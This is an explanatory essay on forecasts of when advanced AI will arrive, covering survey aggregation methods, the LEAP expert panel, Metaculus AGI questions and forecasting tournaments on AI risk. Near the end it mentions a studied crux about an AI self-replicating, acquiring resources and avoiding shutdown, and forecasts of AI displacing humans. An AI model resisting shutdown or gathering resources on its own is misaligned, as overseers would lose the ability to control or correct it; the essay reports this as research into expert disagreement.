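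Psychologists seem to reserve the term "framing effect" for different presentations of the same information, according to a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which criticises the wording of a question put to a different panel. The two ways of asking about HLMI clearly fit that definition. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is a framing effect only if respondents understand tasks and occupations as two descriptions of one milestone.

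### From three numbers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The team first removes incomplete answers and impossible ones, such as probabilities that fall as time passes. In 2023 this removed nearly 8% of the answers. The team also reads "2033" as 10 where the survey asks for a number of years, and converts "never" to 100 million years.

It can't simply average what remains, because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. So it fits a curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has a shape k and a scale θ, and gives each future time t a density proportional to

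t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ).

Adding up this density from now until time t gives F(t), the probability of arrival by then. For each respondent the software looks for the k and θ that minimise the total squared error,

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²,

where p₁ is the probability that goes with the time t₁, and so on. The combined forecast for any year is the plain average of all the respondents' F values for that year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It is therefore a median date of the averaged curve, and need not be the date that the median respondent would give.

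A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points, but not necessarily the third. The median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. A gamma curve that reaches 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20 reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the 50 that respondents gave. But no gamma curve passes through 5, 20 and 150 years, so the curve fitted to a respondent who gave those answers would be badly wrong.

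Adamczewski found that the fitting procedure fits such respondents' answers poorly. It tends to match two points closely and fit the third badly, and in the worst cases the third is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The curve's odds were 777 times the respondent's.

The cause is the squared error. Replacing 90% with 99.98% costs about as much as replacing 50% with 40%, because both miss by ten percentage points. However, the first turns a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into one in several thousand, while the second is a mild change of opinion. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q it is

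−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)],

and it rises steeply when q approaches 0 or 1 while p does not. By this measure the miss at 90% is about 26 times as bad as the miss at 50%.

He also replaced the gamma distribution with his own flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, although he judged more than 15% of the original fits to be extremely poor. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that the worst misses, though large in odds, are small in percentage points. If 15% of the curves were ten percentage points too high in the same year, the average for that year would be only 1.5 points too high.

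### Means, medians and odds

The choice of how to combine the individual curves matters more. Averaging probabilities, as Grace's team does, gives little weight to how sceptical a sceptic is. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 10%, and in a second case 0.1% and 10%:

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
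| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The first forecaster has become ten times as doubtful, but the mean barely changes. The last column is calculated by converting each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the two odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives extreme forecasts more weight than the mean does, which helps if the forecasters who give them are well informed and hurts if they are overconfident.

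The geometric mean fails on this survey's data because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers. One could cap the extreme answers first, but the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that capping all answers at 10% and 90% gives roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. He therefore thinks the ordinary mean discounts extreme forecasts too much, since respondents were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

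Averaging the years is no better. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, a result that fewer than 1% of respondents can produce by answering "never" if the software records each "never" as 100 million years.

The remaining option is to take the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year. Conveniently, taking the median of the years they give for each probability produces the same curve. This curve starts lower than the mean and ends higher. Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 0%, 1%, 5%, 60% and 90% by some early year. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. By a later year they give 20%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is 77% and the median is 95%. The median is unaffected by how far the minority is from everyone else, so it produces a narrower range of dates.

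The median can be a poor summary when opinion splits into two camps. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If the camps are almost equal in size, a few people switching sides can move the median from near 0% to near 100% but would hardly change the mean.

His own headline forecast uses the median and the flexible curves. It also pools the answers on tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each:

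| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, averaged gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 is his recalculation of the published 2116. The combined median date is 26 years later than the published HLMI date, mostly because he pools the two questions. When he keeps them separate, his methods give median dates very similar to the published ones.

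He has very low confidence that median aggregation is an improvement, and moderate confidence in the pooling. He favors pooling partly because a single combined date would stop writers from choosing the one they prefer. Of seven articles he found that cited a date for HLMI or FAOL from the 2023 round, six reported only HLMI and the seventh reported both. But if HLMI and FAOL are different events, the combined date of 2073 is a forecast of neither, and the equal weighting is arbitrary.

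He is more confident that summaries should show how much respondents disagree. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Some of that spread comes from the different wordings, so researchers would disagree less if they all answered the same question. He would also prefer that people quote two points on the curve, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single median year.

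### What a constant method can still show

These effects are larger than the changes that make the news when AI Impacts publishes a new round:

| Comparison | Difference in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| FAOL and HLMI, 2023 | 69 years |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast and published HLMI, 2023 | 26 years |
| Fixed years and fixed probabilities, HLMI, 2023 | 17 years |
| HLMI in 2022 and 2023 | 13 years |
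| HLMI in 2023 and 2024 | 5 years |

Changes between rounds can still be meaningful even when the wording or aggregation biases each median. If each round uses the same questions, the same split between wordings and the same method of combining answers, a stable bias affects both dates and largely cancels out when one subtracts them. For this reason, AI Impacts keeps questions that it knows are sensitive to wording.

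Forecasts shortened between 2022 and 2023 even among respondents given the same question wording. Grace and colleagues compared only those who had received the fixed-probabilities wording, using Yuen's test, which removes the most extreme answers before comparing averages. The average time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62. Respondents given the fixed-years wording, which produced later dates in both surveys, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023. The whole 2022 sample had put it 37 years away, so the fixed-years estimate must have shortened by more than three years.

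The venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 explain little of the shift. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML differed from the rest by about a quarter of a year on HLMI and about six years on FAOL, a small difference compared with the 48-year shift in FAOL.

Minor changes in data processing also affect the series. The published 2022 date for HLMI changed by a year because the team altered its code and cleaned the data better. The team also changed how it handles answers of "never", which in 2022 it had replaced with the largest number anyone else gave. However, it reports that the size of the replacement number does not affect the 2023 results.

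The bias from wording may be proportional rather than a fixed number of years. For HLMI, the fixed-years wording roughly doubles the predicted wait. If it always does, a fall from 20 years to 15 under the other wording would appear as a fall from 40 to 30 under the fixed-years wording. The second fall is twice as large in years, but both are cuts of a quarter. It is therefore safer to compare proportional changes in the remaining time across questions than changes in the calendar date.

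The trend also depends on which probability level is compared. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. By 2023, some of the early dates that respondents in 2016 had considered possible had passed without HLMI. The time from each survey to its 10% date still fell from nine years to four.

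## Panels and platforms that record forecasts over time

To learn whether individuals revise their forecasts, researchers have to ask the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed one group of experts about AI since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have entered and changed forecasts on two AGI questions since 2020, but the question pages show only their combined forecast.

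### Who sits on LEAP and how a wave works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the institute picked because policymakers would be likely to consult them. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy researchers. AI Impacts invites every author it can reach, so the two projects sample different but partly overlapping populations.

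Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

The institute sends out a survey, or "wave", about once a month, usually with a theme. The second wave, on AI in science, ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and drew 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Of the experts, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between these four groups, so the mix may matter less than expected.

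In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as AI Impacts asks of its respondents. They also explained their forecasts in writing. On many questions they gave 25th and 75th percentiles as well as a median, so the institute could separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement accounted for the rest.

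### What the same people changed

In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the institute repeated a question from Wave 1 for the first time. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at Level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at Level 10. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. Each panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities.

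Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that people gave about nine months apart:

| Group | Mean expected level, Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 in the experts' average is equivalent to each expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. Individual answers changed much more than this modest average. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29 people) fell by more than one.

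The average shifts are probably too large to be chance. If 74% of the changes are within one level, the standard deviation of individual changes is roughly 0.9. Assuming about 50 of the 264 were superforecasters, the standard error is about 0.06 for the experts' average and 0.13 for the superforecasters', so both shifts are around three standard errors from zero. Some of the people whose answers changed a lot will have changed their minds, but others may have had no settled distribution and constructed a new one in 2026, as the wording experiments in AI Impacts' survey suggest many respondents do. Such noise would go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the average.

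The most plausible cause of the shifts is new evidence or changed judgement. The question is about a fixed year, 2040, so the passage of time alone shouldn't change sound answers to it, though it can change median dates. Filling in several surveys about AI probably didn't by itself raise people's answers either, since members of the public hardly changed theirs.

However, this shift was measured only among people who answered both waves. There are nearly 400 experts and superforecasters in total, so about a third of them missed at least one wave. If those people were less interested in AI and had changed their views less, the shift in the matched group overstates how much the whole panel's views changed.

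Superforecasters moved their forecasts almost twice as far as experts did, from a lower starting point. This looks like a reasonable correction, because over the previous 18 months they had underestimated AI progress by more than experts had (Todd 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

The level that forecasters considered most likely changed more than the average did. The share of matched experts who considered Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from Level 7 to Level 8 in Wave 8. These shares exaggerate how far people moved, because someone who gives 36% to Level 7 and 34% to Level 8 needs to shift only two points to change her most likely level. A modal date can likewise jump while the median stays the same.

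LEAP could eventually provide enough data for Augenblick and Rabin's test for over-reaction, which compares the movement in people's probabilities (the sum of the squared changes) with the fall in their uncertainty. If each of the 264 panelists changed the probability of some outcome by ten percentage points, the total movement would be 2.64, close to the minimum of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend. Repeating the question once or twice more would be enough to reach it. But panelists read the same news, so their revisions aren't independent, and careless answers would add movement that looks like over-reaction.

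### An AGI date from a single wave

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that can outperform professionals at non-physical work. In each mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote to its summary, the institute describes a more demanding standard, under which the system must beat the "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

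LEAP panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 for the experts.

These years are conditional on arrival before 2100. With an 80% chance of that, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches

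0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%.

The experts' overall median is halfway in probability between their conditional median (50%, in 2050) and upper quartile (75%, in 2065), which straight-line interpolation puts in about 2057. The superforecasters' overall median must also be later than their conditional median of 2047, but the institute's summary doesn't include the quartiles needed to estimate how much later.

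Even 2057 is only a rough guide, because the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median year. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whose conditional probability rises after the median at the same rate as the experts', 25 points in 15 years:

| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Median year if it arrives | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2050 | 2051 |
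| B | 80% | 2070 | 2077 |
| C | 55% | 2040 | 2064 |

The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real panel, and combining them gives 2057. But the median of the three people's overall medians is 2064. Anyone with the individual answers could avoid this discrepancy by calculating each person's overall median first.

LEAP's experts seem to expect AGI later than AI Impacts' respondents expected HLMI, although HLMI also covers physical tasks and has a stricter cost condition. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 in December 2024. LEAP's experts answered sixteen months later, after many forecasters had moved their dates earlier, yet their overall median is about fifteen years after 2042. Part of the gap may come from LEAP's requirement that a majority of the panel recognise AGI, and part from AI Impacts' instruction to assume no major disruption to science. But the two groups also consist of different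 people, and LEAP's experts spend much longer on their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute appears to have asked LEAP's panelists for their AGI dates only once, so no one can yet say whether they have revised them. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime, the decline of democracies and the date when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which covered the possible benefits of AI. Neither announcement mentions a second round of AGI dates.

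The revised impact forecasts are a poor substitute for revised AGI dates. A panelist could raise her expected impact for 2040 because businesses are adopting AI faster than she had thought, without changing her date for AGI. In Wave 8, superforecasters expected less impact by 2040 than experts did but gave an earlier date for AGI. They also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Repeating the time-horizon question would be a good way to study revisions to dates, since the revisions could soon be checked against METR's measurements.

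### Forecasting the panel's own verdict

The institute wants to score its panelists, but people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. For some questions, including the one about AGI, it therefore asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will later answer.

Some experimental evidence supports using other people's judgements in place of outcomes. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict the forecasts of others, a method they call reciprocal scoring. These forecasters were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group that expected neither kind of scoring. So an incentive to match one's peers can encourage careful forecasting. LEAP's version is more complicated because panelists have to predict verdicts that will come years later, from a panel whose membership may have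 changed.

One such question caused a public dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each as the best match. Murphy and colleagues first reported the results as ordinary probabilities, with the average expert giving the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a forecast of how people will vote is a different number from the probability of the event. Consider an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the share is

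0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises squared error. If the rule penalised absolute error, her best answer would be the median outcome, 20%. Neither number is her own probability, 23%, and no one could work out the 23% from her answer without knowing what she thinks of the panel.

Many panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Some answers may therefore be plain probabilities of rapid progress, which makes the average even harder to interpret.

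The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the LEAP researchers, still defended questions of this type. He argued that a stubborn person might call progress rapid whatever happens, but researchers can score that person's prediction of the panel's verdict. He also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. Both points are fair, but they don't make the 23% a probability. Titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probability as well as a scorable forecast, which would solve most of the problem but make the survey longer.

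A commenter on titotal's article separately objected that the slow scenario is already rather fast. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable general household robot to arrive in mid-2032. A panelist who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the closest match, but making it the slowest option may lead people to imagine more progress than they otherwise would.

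The AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because it asks for a probability. But the 80% still combines two beliefs, one about AI and one about whether the panel will recognise AGI when it arrives. If the institute repeats the question, a change in either belief could move the answer.

### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

Anyone can join Metaculus, enter a probability distribution over dates and change it at any time. The site scores people for accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, this encourages them to return and update their forecasts. The incentive is weak on the AGI questions because no one can know the final score until an AI meets the criteria, and the questions may stay open until about 2200.

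Metaculus's headline figure is the Community Prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it combines all of the site's forecasters and is separate from the forecasts of its selected professionals. Metaculus averages each person's latest distribution, giving more weight to recent ones, and the median is the date at which the averaged curve reaches 50%. In its published formula, the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,700 forecasts, the newest 55 or so would carry half of the total weight, so the community median can depend mostly on a few dozen recent forecasters.

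The weaker of the two AGI questions is the one that a user called Anthony posted in 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the stronger question on another forecasting site, reproduces part of its criteria, and Longterm Wiki has a summary that includes the robotics requirement. For both questions, a single unified system has to pass every test:

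| Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Score 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large question-and-answer benchmark, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
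| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car |

These criteria are precise, but they can delay resolution for reasons that have little to do with AI progress. For example, a company might have a system that could pass all four of the weaker tests but never try it on an Atari game.

### The record from 2020 to October 2026

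In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was about 2051. The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026, and the median was 18 October 2025 when the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. The median had moved about 25 years earlier within a few years, but weakly general AI did not arrive by the forecast date. By the time 1,523 people had made forecasts, some time before December 2024, the median was October 2027.

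Saved copies of the page allow a closer look at the most recent part of the series. The last column is the time from the date of the copy to the median:

| Source and date | Median | Middle 50% | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025 – October 2029 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 | 21 months |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 – June 2030 | 20 months |
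| Anthony, end of October 2025 | October 2027 | | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 – March 2032 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 | 10 months |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved eighteen months later, so the forecast still put it two years away at the end of the period.

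The Metaculus median for the stronger question has moved differently. It was November 2031 with 1,421 forecasters, and April 2030 in a copy of the page with 1,499. At the end of October 2025 it was June 2033. According to Longterm Wiki, it was April 2033 in late February 2026, and a second Longterm Wiki copy lists September 2032 for mid-March. By 20 June it was February 2033, and in October it dropped to November 2030.

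In June 2026 the Metaculus community expected general AI about fourteen years before the date LEAP's superforecasters had given for AGI that spring, even though the Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car. The different milestones probably explain part of the gap, since passing Metaculus's four tests is a much narrower requirement than outperforming leading professionals in every desk job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to forecast, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in this one.

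### Why the weaker date moved later

The passage of time is enough to explain why the median moved from December 2026 to June 2028. In December 2024 the community gave the weaker milestone a 25% chance by September 2025 and a 50% chance by December 2026. Interpolating between these dates puts about 40% of the probability before 20 June 2026. The milestone had not been reached by then, so time alone should have moved the median to the old 70th percentile, which falls in early 2029. The actual median was more than six months earlier, so if anything the community expected faster AI progress than before, even though its median had moved later.

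The same calculation explains why the forecast for the stronger question moved differently. At the end of October 2025 its lower quartile was October 2028, so only about 5% of the probability could have fallen in the following eight months. The passage of time alone would have moved the median six months to a year later, but it moved four months earlier. This suggests that forecasters revised this date too in response to news about AI.

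Strict criteria may also have pushed the weaker date later, but they aren't needed to explain the delay, since passing time already predicts a larger one. Forecasters may have realised that AI systems could do most of what the weaker question requires but that nobody would soon demonstrate all of it in one system. One bettor on Manifold gave this reason for betting against weak AGI by the end of 2025, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the demand for a unified system. If many people came to the same view between October 2025 and June 2026, that would fit the roughly observed pattern of the weaker date moving later while the stronger one stayed where it was, but passing time produces the same pattern. Concern about the criteria may still have cancelled out some of the good news about AI.

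The reasons users attach to the question are of little help. In October 2025, the factor with the most votes on Anthony's question page was a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27, followed by an AI enrolling at an art university in Vienna, with 22. A factor about AI agents reliably completing long chains of steps had one vote.

Changing participation is the hardest explanation to test. The question had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025 and about 1,700 in June 2026, a rounded figure that allows for at most 75 newcomers. If 75 newcomers were also the latest to forecast, they would carry about 60% of the weight under the published formula. Existing members could have had the same effect if those who returned to update held different views from those who stayed away. Metaculus could settle this by publishing the medians of people who forecast on both dates, as the Forecasting Research Institute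 did for its panel.

None of this explains the reversal between June and October 2026, when the median for the weaker question moved more than nine months earlier and the median for the stronger question more than two years earlier. The passage of time pushes forecast dates later, so something else must have outweighed it. For the stronger question, the most likely cause is that forecasters became more optimistic about AI progress, although a few dozen active users could have produced much of the change.

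The drop in the weaker date is harder to interpret. In the copy of 26 October, the lower quartile is 23 September 2026, about a month earlier, so the community placed more than a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated old forecasts, and others may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually recognise it. Without the probability on past dates, the median would be around autumn 2028 instead of September 2027. The June forecast may also have included some probability on past dates, but its lower quartile was five months in the future. Much of the apparent shift to an earlier date could therefore reflect disagreement over whether the milestone has already been reached. The October copy also probably predates the wider reassessment of timelines that thezvi described in November, after METR's report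 on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

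## Experiments in which forecasters exchange arguments

The revisions recorded by panels and platforms reflect reactions to both events and other people's arguments. To study the effect of arguments, the Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together forecasters who disagreed and compared their forecasts before and after weeks or months of discussion. Both experiments mainly concerned the risk of human extinction and similar disasters, but forecasters in the first also gave dates for AGI.

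### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants, though some other summaries swap the two numbers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they saw other teams' forecasts and discussions. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

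The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters for accuracy, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts. It also gave prizes for written rationales. Both rewards encouraged participants to take other people's reasoning seriously, although someone can learn to predict her opponents' forecasts without agreeing with them.

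The tournament approached AGI dates in two ways. One question asked when a single publicly known system would pass four tests, three of them close to those in Metaculus's stronger AGI question and the fourth being Montezuma's Revenge. The other asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by certain years that AGI existed. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians:

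| Group | Date of a system passing all four tests (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029–2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered the first question, and just nine of those experts specialised in AI, but the two groups clearly disagreed. The gap was wider on the Bostrom question, where linear interpolation puts the 50% date at about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for all experts. Both groups also expected slower progress than the Metaculus community, whose median at the end of the tournament was 2040 for a harder set of tests that included the robotics requirement.

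### Convergence within groups but not between them

Hadshar measures convergence by the change in the standard deviation of the participants' median estimates. On the date question, this spread fell by 38% among superforecasters during the tournament but rose by 35% among AI experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts.

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so one person's revision could account for the large increase in standard deviation. For example, if they began at 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 50%, and only one forecast changed, from 50% to 73%, the standard deviation would triple. The superforecasters' convergence is harder to dismiss because it rests on about thirty people, but it could reflect conformity as well as persuasion.

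A smaller spread among superforecasters also doesn't mean that they moved towards the experts. The two groups' median dates were still fourteen years apart at the end of the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views on existential threats, the tournament's main subject.

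But the participants' forecasts also depended heavily on how they were asked, as in the wording experiments on AI researchers. In a follow-up survey with no rewards or discussion, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. This survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or have a comparable economic effect, which may explain some of the contrast with their earlier date of 2060. The stricter definition can't explain why about 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Their median chance of world output growing by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, even though the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070.

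### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants had never properly debated AI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought many of them had not encountered the arguments about extinction before. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people saw recent AI progress as hype, so he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

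The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the earlier tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the team expected to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

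The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

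The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes included extinction and a collapse that kept the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

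The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's forecasts fell. Arguments account for only part of that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4. One of the three had gone from 60% to 30%. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which is much closer to being persuaded by an argument. The experiment had no comparison group that followed the news without joining the debate, so it can't measure how much of the movement came from the news and how much from the debate.

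The experiment bears on timelines indirectly, because its before-and-after forecasts concern the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, fairly close to the sceptics' 30%. Much of their disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 may therefore be about timing, but the experiment doesn't show whether debate changed anyone's timelines.

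### How much a near-term question could settle

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions, and participants later spent about an hour on each of four detailed questions. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that it would happen by 2030 and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did.

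One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their forecasts. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

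A question can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is to come true. This follows from the martingale property. If both give a crux the same probability, the expected difference between their forecasts stays where it is today. An invented example shows how disagreement about the crux changes this:

| Forecaster | Risk today | Chance of the crux | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
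|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 40% | 34% | 19% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The gap is 24 points today. An observer who gives the crux a 25% chance, halfway between the two, expects a gap of

0.25 × 28.5 + 0.75 × 18.5 = 21 points.

If both forecasters had also given the crux a 25% chance, and their current risk estimates were unchanged, the expected gap between them would have remained at least 24 points, however they planned to update on the answer. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction, so questions resolving by 2030 could do little to reconcile them.

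The sceptics' low starting point also limited how much they could expect their forecasts to move. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%. The concerned group's best cruxes mostly involved research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' involved lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups.

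The last result probably would not hold for timelines. Progress in capabilities may be weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, but it is much stronger evidence about when AI will be able to do most jobs. A similar experiment on AGI dates could therefore find stronger cruxes, such as whether AI reaches a certain time horizon by a given year.

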